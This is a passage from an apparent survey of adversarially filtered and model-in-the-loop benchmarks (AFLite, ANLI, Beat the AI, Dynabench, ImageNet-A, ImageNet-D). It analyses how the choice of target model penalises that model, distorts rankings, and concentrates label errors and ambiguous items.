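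On every dataset except Cosmos QA, the weakest models (the MiniBERTas and BERT-Base) instead did slightly better as the target got stronger. They would not have improved if weaker models also missed every item that a stronger model missed. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak target keeps the items that break those rules, and other weak models then do worse than chance on them. A strong target gets such items right, so AFLite removes them.

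### Did the rankings change because of the target or by chance?

The models' ranking changed with the target, even among models unrelated to it. It changed most on MNLI and SNLI. On the two commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order varied.

One interpretation is that filtered test sets are unreliable for comparing models. Phang and colleagues also give a more charitable one. Filtering against a stronger model leaves a larger share of items that are too hard for every model. Models are close to guessing on these items, so their rankings there are largely random. This explanation fits the results well, since the rankings were least stable on the two tests where scores had fallen almost to chance.

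Nearly all the models that shared a pretrained base with the target fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already ranked too low to drop further. Noise cannot explain this pattern, because random reshuffling among 18 models and four datasets would have moved quite a few of these models up.

Rankings make the penalty easy to detect, but they exaggerate its size when models have similar scores. With the strongest targets, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI, an average gap of 0.6 points between neighbours. Losing 3 points would be enough to drop a model five places.

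The experiment may also miss part of the penalty, because a ranking does not reveal weaknesses that the target shares with its competitors. Most of the models were transformers broadly similar to BERT, and Phang and colleagues left out GPT-3 and networks that are not transformers. A model from a more distant family might have gained more, as SigLIP-B/16 did compared with ImageNet-trained networks.

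### Filtering and annotator agreement

MNLI and SNLI include the individual votes of crowd workers. Five people labelled each test item, and the builders kept it only if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues used these votes to find out what kind of items AFLite selects.

On the full MNLI test, average agreement was 88.5%. It was 81.3% among the items that survived filtering with BERT-Base, 75.4% with RoBERTa-Large and 73.2% with DeBERTa v3 Large. The decline on SNLI was almost the same, from 88.1% to 73.2%. Among the items that AFLite removed in its first round, agreement was about 90% whichever model was used for filtering.

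An agreement of 73% is low, because the rule of three votes out of five already guarantees at least 60%. For the average to be 73.2%, at least a third of the surviving items must have had only three matching votes. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They do not object to keeping such items, but think models should then predict how the votes divide, because accuracy counts the majority label as the only right answer even when the vote was three to two.

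Le Bras and colleagues had presented nearly the same numbers as a success. Their figure for human performance on SNLI, also based on the five votes, fell from 88.1% on the full test to 77.8% after filtering with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score fell by 30 points, so they concluded that filtering had made the test much harder for models and only somewhat harder for people. Both descriptions are accurate, but a later model that scored above roughly 75% on such a set would match the majority vote more often than a typical worker did.

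All 18 targets over-selected these items, so the items are part of the shared difficulty. Filtering with a panel of models would spread the target penalty more evenly, but as Phang and colleagues note, it would not solve this problem.

### Writing questions against three models

AFLite can only choose among existing items, but in model-in-the-loop collection people write new ones and can adapt to the target model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of collection with different target models. The task was reading comprehension in the format of SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a stretch of words in a given passage. A crowd worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. If the model's answer overlapped too much with the worker's, the model won and the worker tried again.

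Bartolo and colleagues ran this task three times under the same rules, against BiDAF (a reading network that predates BERT), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Workers beat BiDAF in 59% of attempts, BERT in 47% and RoBERTa in 44%. Each run produced 12,000 questions, 1,000 of them for the final test. The researchers dropped any test question that none of three other workers could answer.

The question writers found different weaknesses in different models. In a sample of 100 questions per set, 11 of those written against BiDAF asked for a comparison, such as which of two things is larger, compared with 1 written against BERT and 3 written against RoBERTa. BiDAF also did far worse than the other two models on DROP, another reading test, in which comparisons are common.

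Bartolo and colleagues measured a target penalty most directly by retraining each target on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original networks, by construction, answered none of the questions in their own sets exactly. Over ten retrainings, the average share of exact answers on the same sets was 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa.

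A retrained copy has the same design and training data as the target and should be about as accurate on ordinary questions. The only relevant difference is that nobody wrote questions to fool it. Its whole score on the set is therefore a target penalty, specifically the part caused by accidents of one training run. People gave the exact answer to only 59% to 64% of the questions, so a copy of BERT or RoBERTa scored more than a quarter as high as people did without being any better than the original.

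The penalty should be at least as large when measured against a model from another family as against a copy of the target, because a copy shares the target's design and training data.

The same test gave a score of only about 2% for ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A's filter required repeated failures, whereas in *Beat the AI* one failure by one network was enough. Writers who keep trying until the model fails will also find many of its accidental failures. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models at once, so that the questions depend less on any one network.

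They also tested all three models on all three sets, again after training them only on ordinary SQuAD questions. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly correct.

| Model tested | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF, retrained | 56.7% | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| BERT, retrained | 74.8% | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
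| RoBERTa, retrained | 73.2% | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |
| People | not given | 62.6% | 63.9% | 58.7% |

(BERT's score on its own set is 24.4% here and 18.9% in the retraining experiment. The other two models have the same scores in both.)

BERT and RoBERTa are almost equally accurate on SQuAD, so they are a good pair for testing the effect of swapping the filtering model. RoBERTa leads by 7 points on the questions written against BERT, or by 12 using the lower figure for BERT. It trails by 1 point on the questions written against RoBERTa. The change in RoBERTa's lead, between 8 and 14 points, is the sum of the two family penalties, so the average penalty is 4 to 7 points.

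On the questions written against BERT, the original BERT scores zero and RoBERTa, an equally accurate model from a different family, scores 31%. A newly trained copy of BERT would recover 19 to 24 of those 31 points, so that part of the penalty is specific to the original network. The other 7 to 12 points come from the difference in model family. On the questions written against RoBERTa, almost all of the 17-point penalty is specific to the individual network.

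BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, gets its best score on the questions written against it. For a weak model, the added difficulty of questions written against a stronger model outweighs the advantage of not being their target.

### Training on similar questions

Each run also produced 10,000 training questions, so Bartolo and colleagues could measure the effect of training on similar data. BERT trained only on SQuAD scored 24.4% on the questions written against it. Adding training questions from the same set raised its score to 43.7%. The same change raised RoBERTa's score on the questions written against it from 16.1% to 34.7%. Both gains are about 19 points, which is larger than the family penalty and about as large as the gain from retraining.

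Extra training questions also helped when they were written against a different model. Those written against BiDAF, a much weaker model, raised BERT to 40.9% and RoBERTa to 31.9%. The two models gained nearly as much from these questions as from questions written against themselves, so most of what they learned must have been about hard questions in general. BiDAF gained under 3 points from the questions written against it. Exposure to hard examples helps only a model that can learn from them, and it may fail to help for other reasons, as when fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on most of ImageNet-A produced no clear gain.

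Even after training on SQuAD and all 30,000 new questions, models were still at a disadvantage on questions written against their own type. RoBERTa scored 3.0 points higher than BERT on the set written against BERT, but 1.4 points lower on the set written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues took this as a hint that each type of model has its own weaknesses. The same training brought RoBERTa to 59.8% on the set written against BiDAF, less than 3 points below human performance. The researchers warned that sets built against a weak model risk becoming outdated.

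### Model-in-the-loop sets with more test-takers

Phang and colleagues gave the *Beat the AI* questions, which they call AdversarialQA, to most of their 18 models. All of these models again scored lower as the target got stronger, and there were signs that the targets lost more than the others. Phang and colleagues also used ANLI, an inference test that crowd workers wrote in three rounds. The target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the other two, each trained on MNLI, SNLI and any earlier rounds.

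About half of the models scored at chance on ANLI's first round. Nearly all scored at chance on the second and third rounds, except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance on both later rounds.

A model scores below chance only if it consistently prefers wrong answers. Phang and colleagues tested their own copy of RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned on MNLI and SNLI alone, rather than the network the workers had written against, so the consistent failures must extend beyond one training run. Those two datasets cannot be the whole cause, because the other models were also trained on them and mostly scored at chance. The most likely source is RoBERTa's pretraining.

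Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about model-in-the-loop collection because their study included only two of the target models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by its own target model's score.

### Large language models as filters

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests how safely large language models handle medical conversations in Japanese. Its filter kept questions that the filtering models refused to answer, which could have inflated those models' safety scores. Fifteen models from the five families used for filtering scored much higher than three models from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. The researchers attribute the gap to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group, not to the filter. They may be right, but the comparison cannot separate the two explanations without a model from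 another family that is equally safe on unfiltered questions.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) comes closer to a real swap, since it tries several filtering models on multiple-choice questions about law. The filter keeps only the items for which the filtering model cannot pick the right option without reading the question. Most of the other models could not do this either, once the researchers had corrected for each model's preference for certain answer positions. A few could, and GPT-5.6 recovered 51.5% of the answers in a set filtered until another model failed. No version of the filter guaranteed that a better model would also fail.

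The same study found that the filter lowered a model's score more when the answers that model chose without seeing the question agreed more often with the filtering model's. This would be expected if the drop in score depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. But the relationship is based on only twelve data points, and one of them accounts for most of it, so the researchers present it only as a hypothesis to test.

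## Collecting new test items against newer models

Dynamic re-collection filters new test items against later models, which can show how much of those models' scores on older sets came from those sets being filtered only against earlier models.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced ANLI, the inference test on which Phang and colleagues found that most other models scored at chance in the later rounds. A crowd worker received a short passage and one of the three inference labels, wrote a sentence to fit the label, and immediately saw the target model's answer. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the others. Two more workers checked each sentence that had fooled the model, a third settled disagreements, and only confirmed failures went into the test sets.

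| Round | Target | Training data of the target | Confirmed failures per 100 sentences | Median time per confirmed failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT-Large | SNLI and MNLI | 18 | 125 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa-Large | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | 8 | 189 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa-Large | The same, plus round 2 | 9 | 157 seconds |

In the second and third rounds, the workers faced several copies of RoBERTa, trained from different random starting values, and the system picked one at random for each attempt. This made it harder to exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round also added news, fiction and other texts to the Wikipedia passages. The failure rate on that round's Wikipedia passages alone was 7 per 100.

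The test scores depend heavily on which model was the target. Guessing would give 33%. The last column shows accuracy on MNLI, which was collected without a target model.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SNLI and MNLI (target of round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI and MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
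| RoBERTa, plus FEVER and round 1 (target of round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, plus round 2 (target of round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| BERT, all of the data | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet, all of the data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa, all of the data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

The first two rows compare BERT and RoBERTa after the same training. RoBERTa leads by 48 points on the round written against BERT, but trails by 3.5 and 6.7 points on the rounds written against RoBERTa. On MNLI it leads by 4 points. RoBERTa would look far better than BERT at inference on the first round alone, but worse on the third alone.

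As in Phang and colleagues' tests, a RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI scores well below chance on the later rounds. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses of the whole model class. BERT has some of these weaknesses too, since its score of 29% is slightly below chance.

Training on a round helps with that round, but it did not keep RoBERTa from scoring poorly on the next one. After training on round 2, RoBERTa's score on that round rose from 19% to 44%, but the new target model scored only 20% on round 3.

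Some of the gain from training may have little to do with inference. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa on all of the data but showed it only the workers' sentences, without the passages. It scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Reading the passage therefore added less than 3 points on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign of how hard the test sets are. It also means that much of RoBERTa's rise on round 2, from 25% with ordinary training to 49% with all of the data, could come from learning to predict a sentence's label from its wording.

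Part of the test data came from workers who wrote none of the training data. Models trained only on SNLI and MNLI did about as well on this part as on the whole test set, but models trained on all three rounds scored 3 to 5 points lower on it. Nie and colleagues called the difference negligible. It is small compared with the total gain, but it suggests that the models had learned some habits of particular writers.

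### Separating the target penalty from difficulty

Items from a second round of collection are usually harder for every model than those from the first, and the target penalty also moves from one model to another. Testing two models on two sets can separate these effects. In the invented example below, A is an older model, B is a newer one, and each was the target of one set. The scores are for retrained copies, because the original models would score zero by construction on the sets that targeted them.

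| Model | Set filtered against A | Set filtered against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 15% |
| B | 50% | 25% |
| C, never a target | 40% | 25% |

B leads A by 30 points on the first set and by 10 on the second. If being the target lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, B's real lead is the average of the two leads, 20 points, and the penalty is half the difference between them, 10 points. Adding 10 points back to each target's score on its own set gives A 30% on the first set and 15% on the second, and B 50% and 35%. The second set is then 15 points harder for both models.

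Without a penalty for being the target, B would lead A by the same amount on both sets, however hard the second set was. If A and B were equally able and only the target changed, each would lead by 10 points on the set collected against the other.

The scores of A and B alone can't show whether the two models' penalties are equal. Penalties of 15 points for A and 5 for B would produce the same scores, and B's real lead would then be 15 points instead of 20. C helps because it was never a target. It loses 15 points between the sets, so the second set is 15 points harder for a model that wasn't a target. A loses only 5, which is 10 fewer than C, because it is at a disadvantage on the first set. B loses 25, which is 10 more than C, because it is at a disadvantage on the second.

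The same calculation works for ANLI, with BERT as A, RoBERTa as B and XLNet, a language model from the same period with a different training method, as C. The versions trained on all of the data are the best choice because none of them scores close to zero. From round 1 to round 2, XLNet loses 16.9 points, BERT loses 9.1 and RoBERTa loses 24.9, so both penalties are about 8 points. Using round 3 instead of round 2 gives penalties of 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa.

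These estimates assume that a target penalty simply adds to the effect of difficulty, which is doubtful on ANLI. On round 2, the three models score within 2.4 points of one another and not far above the RoBERTa that never saw the passages. When a set is so hard that every model relies on the same clues, their scores end up close together, and the model that did best on the easier set drops the most, whether or not there is a target penalty.

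However, bunching alone can't make a better model score below a weaker one. XLNet is slightly behind RoBERTa on SNLI and MNLI, but ahead of it by 1.8 points on round 2 and by 3.9 on round 3. The round 3 lead is roughly twice the sampling error for 1,200 items. RoBERTa's penalty on round 3 is therefore probably between 4 and 10 points, which overlaps with the 4 to 7 points that different model families lost in *Beat the AI*.

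### Dynabench

HellaSwag repeated SWAG's collection process once, against a newer model. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) proposed doing this routinely. The team, from Facebook AI Research and several universities, built a website where people try to fool a current model and other people check the results. It started with four tasks, two of which reused the data from ANLI and *Beat the AI*. By the time of the paper, it held about 170,000 examples for inference, 36,000 for question answering, 20,000 for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 41,000 for detecting hate speech. Depending on the task, 33% to 44% of the examples were confirmed model errors.

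In the hate-speech task, trained analysts wrote texts to target a RoBERTa model that had first learned from 470,000 hateful or abusive statements. After each of four rounds, the researchers retrained the model with the new texts added. The target models did worse on data from later rounds, and the later models had the highest accuracy on every round. Higher accuracy on rounds that a model has trained on could reflect only familiarity with the data, so HateCheck, a separate collection of diagnostic tests, is more informative. The final model scored 94% on it, better than the models that HateCheck's builders had presented.

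Kiela and colleagues also noted that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, and concluded that dependence on one target model was not necessarily a big problem yet. But a penalty of several points was enough to reverse the ranking of RoBERTa and XLNet. For a fourth inference round, Kiela and colleagues used two target models with different architectures.

They conceded that no procedure can account for models that don't exist yet. Their best answer was that a varied group of current models is a fair substitute if those models are already good at the task. GPT-3 offers some support for this, since not being targeted did little for a model that couldn't do the task. It appeared after ANLI and was never a target, but with only a few worked examples in the prompt it scored barely above chance.

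Kiela and colleagues hoped to test models automatically on every round. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that does much of this. Researchers upload their models instead of reporting scores, and the service runs them. It can then test an old model on a new round, as the two-by-two comparison requires. *Dynatask* (2022) extended the platform with a software library for setting up new tasks.

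### Images aimed at newer models

Two image sets aimed mainly at CLIP allow a rough version of the reverse test, which evaluates older models on a set built around a newer model's failures.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argued that researchers had typically built the existing test sets around ImageNet-trained models, which may make CLIP look more robust than it is. They built a new set, CounterAnimal, to look for CLIP's own weaknesses. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal that are also ImageNet classes, with one group of photographs showing the animals in their typical surroundings and another showing them against unusual backgrounds. CLIP models did reasonably well on the first group and much worse on the second. According to the project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet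 Models?*, models trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP.

A target penalty predicts this reversal, but the evidence is indirect. The main measure is the drop in score between the two groups, and a model can have a smaller drop while still scoring lower on both. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot be the only cause of the drops. If the two groups of photographs differ in other ways, those differences may contribute to the drops.

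*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a plain filter. Zhang and colleagues used an image generator to produce images of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. A large CLIP model got about 94% to 96% of these images right. They then kept only the images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet all misclassified. People checked the remaining images, which left 4,835.

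On ImageNet-D, ImageNet-trained models that were not used for filtering scored between 7% and 14%, while three CLIP models that were not used for filtering scored about 22%. The ImageNet-trained models stayed behind even though three of the four models used for filtering were CLIP models, but their disadvantage was smaller than on ObjectNet, which was not filtered against any model. CLIP ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101 both classify about 68% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly in these tests. On ObjectNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 leads by 22.5 points and makes a third fewer errors than ResNet-101. On ImageNet-D, it leads by 9.3 points and makes a ninth fewer errors.

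The narrower lead could reflect a penalty for the CLIP family, but generated images could also suit CLIP less well than ObjectNet's photographs do. Accuracy on the unfiltered generated images would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report it only for the one large CLIP model. The targets also included a ResNet-50, which complicates the comparison because it may have lowered the older family's scores too.

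Having the same design as the ResNet-50 used for filtering seems to make little difference to a model's score. In a comparison of training methods, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet-50 that scored 10.2%. This was presumably a different network from the one used for filtering, which should have scored zero. ResNet-34 scored 9.7% and ResNet-101 scored 12.6%, so the ResNet-50's score is about what one would expect for its size.

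ImageNet-D also includes a visual question-answering test. Zhang and colleagues asked LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two models that answer questions about pictures, to name the main object by choosing between the right class and the wrong class that the large CLIP model had ranked highest. LLaVA scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, and MiniGPT-4 scored 72.0%. On ordinary ImageNet images, they scored 79% and 89%. On a similar set of real ImageNet photographs that the filtering models had got wrong, LLaVA scored only 41%, so it chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than the right one. The target can therefore affect a score through the wrong options as well as through the choice of images.

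Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of exposure to similar data by further training a small ResNet-18 on ImageNet plus about 111,000 generated images that the filtering models had classified correctly. Its score on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%, higher than any of the three CLIP models not used for filtering. Adding the same number of ordinary ImageNet images raised it only to 10.4%. On ObjectNet, the generated images raised the score by 4.6 points and the ordinary ones by 3.3. Most of the 19-point gain on ImageNet-D therefore came from familiarity with this kind of image, and easy examples were enough to produce it.

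For ImageNetV2, researchers collected new photographs from Flickr and followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, so no classifier's errors influenced which images they chose. Models scored lower on the new images, but the ranking of ImageNet-trained models stayed almost exactly the same. New items alone therefore don't necessarily change a ranking, and a reversal like the one between BERT and RoBERTa on ANLI needs another explanation, such as the choice of target model.

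### The case against re-collection

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued against building tests from a target model's failures, whether once or in rounds. A model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the target or just by making different ones, because the test lacks the items that would reveal those different errors. The method therefore rewards models that are "different without being better". Bowman and Dahl pointed out that developers could exploit this, for example by avoiding all of the target's training data.

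ANLI's second round shows that this worry is realistic. BERT, trained on SNLI, MNLI and round 1, scores 32.6% on the second round, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus FEVER, scores 19.3%. BERT leads by 13 points without having learned anything useful for the round, since guessing would score about the same as BERT.

Their other main objection is that a filter removes whatever the target model already does well, even if it is an essential part of the task. ANLI's content did shift in this way. Nie and colleagues sorted 500 items from each round by the kind of reasoning involved, and the share that involved numbers and quantities fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third, though the new kinds of passage in round 3 may account for some of this. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labelled all three development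 sets in finer detail so that researchers could compare models on each type of inference.

Bowman and Dahl would rather have better ordinary test sets, with broad coverage, reliable labels and enough items to detect small differences. These are expensive to build when models already score highly, because detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Bowman and Dahl estimated that half a million natural language inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about annotation speed.

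Kiela and colleagues had answers to several of these points. They recommended testing models on all the rounds so far and on good static sets, perhaps giving more weight to recent rounds, just as programmers keep old software tests when they write new ones. This answers the coverage objection fairly well. It also limits how much a model can gain just by making different errors from the target model, because trading one kind of error for another gains nothing on an unfiltered set. But it does not make the score on the latest round fair to the model that round was collected against.

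They also defended the emphasis on failures, arguing that average performance is a poor guide to how a system will behave in a critical application, and that people who try to break a model show where it is weak. Bowman and Dahl partly agree. They see a place for occasional competitions where people attack several systems and compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each. ANLI's failure rates are a rough version of this comparison. They fell from 18 to 7 per 100 sentences on Wikipedia passages, although the later workers also had more attempts per passage and better pay.

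### Limits on what more rounds can achieve

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models keep improving over successive rounds of data collection. In each round of their basic setup, developers fit a classifier to the current data with an error rate of at most ε, annotators find the cases it gets wrong, and the organisers mix these cases with the original data and the errors from all earlier rounds. The final predictions are made by a vote across all the classifiers.

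If developers could fit the data perfectly, three rounds would be enough. No classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any case and the majority would always be right. With imperfect fitting, three rounds reduce the vote's error to the order of ε² (1% when ε is 10%), assuming the starting data resemble the cases of interest.

Beyond that, more rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which it never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds the organisers run and however they weight them. The error persists because a classifier that concentrates on the newest failures may misclassify cases that earlier classifiers got right.

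To see whether this happens outside a proof, they simulated the process 100 times with CIFAR-10 images and 50 times with SNLI sentences. They used only items that one initial model classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. Instead of using annotators, they gave more weight to the items that each new classifier got wrong. In both simulations the error levelled off above zero. The CIFAR-10 runs that started well stayed ahead, and additional rounds did not make up for a poor start.

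A more complicated design reduces the error further, to the order of ε³, though it can still be as high as ε³/2 in bad cases. The organisers run the three-round procedure, collect the errors of the combined result, and repeat this until they have three combined results, which then vote. This takes nine rounds of model building, three times as many as ANLI had.

Items without a clear right answer cause a different problem, because no model can learn them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 two-choice items have labels no better than a coin toss. Every model gets about 25 of these wrong. If a model also fails on 25 of the other items, half of its errors are noise. If a better model fails on only 5 of the other items, about 83% of its errors are noise. Shirali and colleagues proved that such items can come to make up a substantial share of the data when they are more common than the errors developers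 leave behind. ANLI reduces this risk by having other workers check items, but the checks have to be stricter when the target model is better.

These theorems are about how good the resulting models become, not whether the test scores are fair to each model. But they give less reason to expect that the errors of newer and newer target models will gradually cover the whole task.

### Comparing fixed and re-collected sets

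Each approach has a different weakness when scores from several years have to be compared.

| | Fixed filtered set | Re-collected rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparability over time | Every model answers the same items, but later ones may have seen them | Scores from different rounds have no common scale unless some models take both |
| Fairness to the target | The original target stays at a disadvantage, and all later models are exempt | The newest target is at a disadvantage against its competitors |
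| Coverage | Weighted towards one old model's failures | Shifts with each target, so the organisers have to keep the old rounds |
| Cost | One collection | A new collection each time, with failures harder to find as models improve |

Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an example at about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI. They argued that the higher price could still be a bargain if datasets like ANLI last longer. They saw comparability as the main obstacle to wider use, but noted that machine translation researchers already accept that scores from different years' tests are not comparable.

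Anchor items, a standard tool of educational testing, can put scores from different rounds on a common scale. The organisers include the same unfiltered items in every round and give them to every model. Suppose an old model scores 60% on round 1 and a new one scores 60% on round 3. If the old model scores 50% on the anchors and the new one scores 70%, the new model is better and, on the common scale, round 3 is harder for it than round 1 was for the old one. The anchor scores don't show how much of that extra difficulty is a target penalty, so it is still worth running the old model on the new round.

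Anchors have to be hard enough to separate good models. SNLI and MNLI would do this poorly as anchors for ANLI, because the models all score close to 90% on them. The organisers also need several hundred anchors, since even with 500 the sampling error on the difference between two models is 2 to 3 points. They need to keep the anchors private so that later models do not train on them.

Filtering against several models, as *Humanity's Last Exam* did, reduces dependence on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues built test sets from the shared failures of one to eight models and gave them to three models not used in the filtering. Those three models' scores fell as the number of filtering models grew, although the decline slowed after four. The filtering models need to come from different families, because ANLI's later rounds picked at random among several RoBERTa models and still concentrated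 on weaknesses that all RoBERTas share.

Organisers could also choose target models from several families, aim each item at just one of them, picked at random, and record which. They could then score each target separately on the items aimed at it and on those aimed at the others. The second score would avoid much of the disadvantage of being a target. The difference between the two scores, adjusted for how hard each group of items is for the other models, would measure that disadvantage directly. With four targets, each model's second score would use about three quarters of the items. None of the items would be aimed at a model released later, so its fairest comparison would be with the four targets' scores on the items not aimed at them.

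## Label errors, ambiguity and human accuracy in filtered sets

Filtering on a model's failures keeps mislabelled items along with hard ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images have wrong labels, and the target model's predictions differ from the labels on 100 images. If the model recognises the objects in the ten mislabelled images, its predictions differ from their labels, so the filter keeps all ten images. Unless people remove them, the mislabelled images' share rises from 1% of the pool to 10% of the test set.

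Guo expresses this as a formula:

share of wrong labels after filtering = share before × (share of mislabelled items kept) / (share of all items kept)

The example's assumption that every mislabelled item survives is too pessimistic for ImageNet. Keeping only the validation images that ResNet-50 gets wrong leaves 23.5% of the set and raises the share of wrong labels from 11.1% to 27.6%. By the formula, this filter keeps only about 58% of the mislabelled images. On the other 42%, ResNet-50's prediction matched the incorrect label, probably because its training labels came from the same process.

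Stricter filters concentrate the errors further. Keeping only the images that all 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers failed on left 1,892 of the 50,000, and about 61% of these had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no model recognised, the kind of image a difficulty filter is meant to select.

Ambiguous items also remain after filtering, as the low annotator agreement after AFLite suggested. Guo tested this on VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures with ten human answers each. On 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave the official answer. That share was 66% among the questions that six vision-language models all failed.

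Guo also applied ImageNet-A's ten-crop rule to ImageNet images of the 200 classes, with each of eight models as the filter. Before filtering, 6.5% of these images were mislabelled, and the labelled object typically covered 44% of the picture.

| Filtering model | Images kept | Wrong labels | Typical share of the picture covered by the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 861 | 14.1% | 23% |
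| ResNet-18 | 373 | 21.7% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 223 | 24.2% | 20% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 160 | 31.2% | 20% |
| ViT-B/16 | 167 | 33.5% | 20% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 135 | 38.5% | 24% |
| DINOv2 | 82 | 41.5% | 17% |
| BEiTv2-Large | 58 | 56.9% | 22% |

(The last column covers only correctly labelled images.)

The share of wrong labels rises from 14% with AlexNet, the oldest model, to 57% with BEiTv2-Large, a recent vision transformer. A new test set filtered against a current model therefore needs more thorough label checks than ImageNet-A received.

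### Audits of ImageNet-A's labels

If ImageNet-A's candidate photographs had been like ImageNet's, about a quarter of those that passed the filter would have been mislabeled. Manual selection must have removed many of the mislabeled ones. Three later checks give different estimates of how many remain.

For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), ten volunteers went through all 7,500 images to draw a box around each object. The researchers dropped 127 images, or 1.7%, because they showed several classes or because the volunteers could not recognise the object even when they knew the label. One picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. The 1.7% figure is probably low, since people who already know the label can easily overlook an error.

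*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* used two models instead, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2. They gave the same answer for 3,541 of ImageNet-A's images, and 14.8% of these shared answers contradicted the label. On ordinary images of the same classes, only 2.6% contradicted the corrected ImageNet labels. Treating the difference as label errors gives 433 images, or 5.8% of the set. The researchers call this a lower bound, but that depends on the two models sharing mistakes no more often on ImageNet-A than on ordinary photographs. They may well share more, because the filter selected pictures that mislead classifiers.

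Guo had one person judge 200 random images without seeing any model's answer. The annotator reached a decision on 140 and found 14 wrong labels, an error rate of 10% (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). The other 60 were unclear, and the rate across all 200 would be 7% if their labels were all right and 37% if they were all wrong. In a test on images with known answers, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels, and correcting for this raises the 10% estimate to 14%. Two AI models judging a larger sample flagged 4.0% of it, but they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels the annotator had found.

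### How well people do

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. The paper's main text gives no sample size or procedure for this figure. If the students tested had also selected the images, the estimate is probably too high for people who had not seen the images before.

Li and colleagues describe their human test in more detail, but they ran it on a different set, ImageNet-A-Plus. To build this set, they cropped ImageNet-A's photographs around the objects, left out very small objects, and removed every image that ResNet-50 then recognised, which left 3,286 images. Four adults studied three ordinary photographs of each class and then had to score 90% on ordinary ImageNet images. Two of them failed. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus. The best classifier in the study, a version of EfficientNet-B7,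 scored 49.6% on the full set.

For 47 of the 600 images (8%), neither person gave the labelled answer. Someone who sees only the picture will rarely guess a wrong label, so nearly all the mislabelled images should be among these 47. This suggests that at most about 8% of ImageNet-A-Plus is mislabelled, and that the rate for ImageNet-A is in the lower part of Guo's range. The 8% is not a strict limit, because Li and colleagues had already dropped the 127 worst images.

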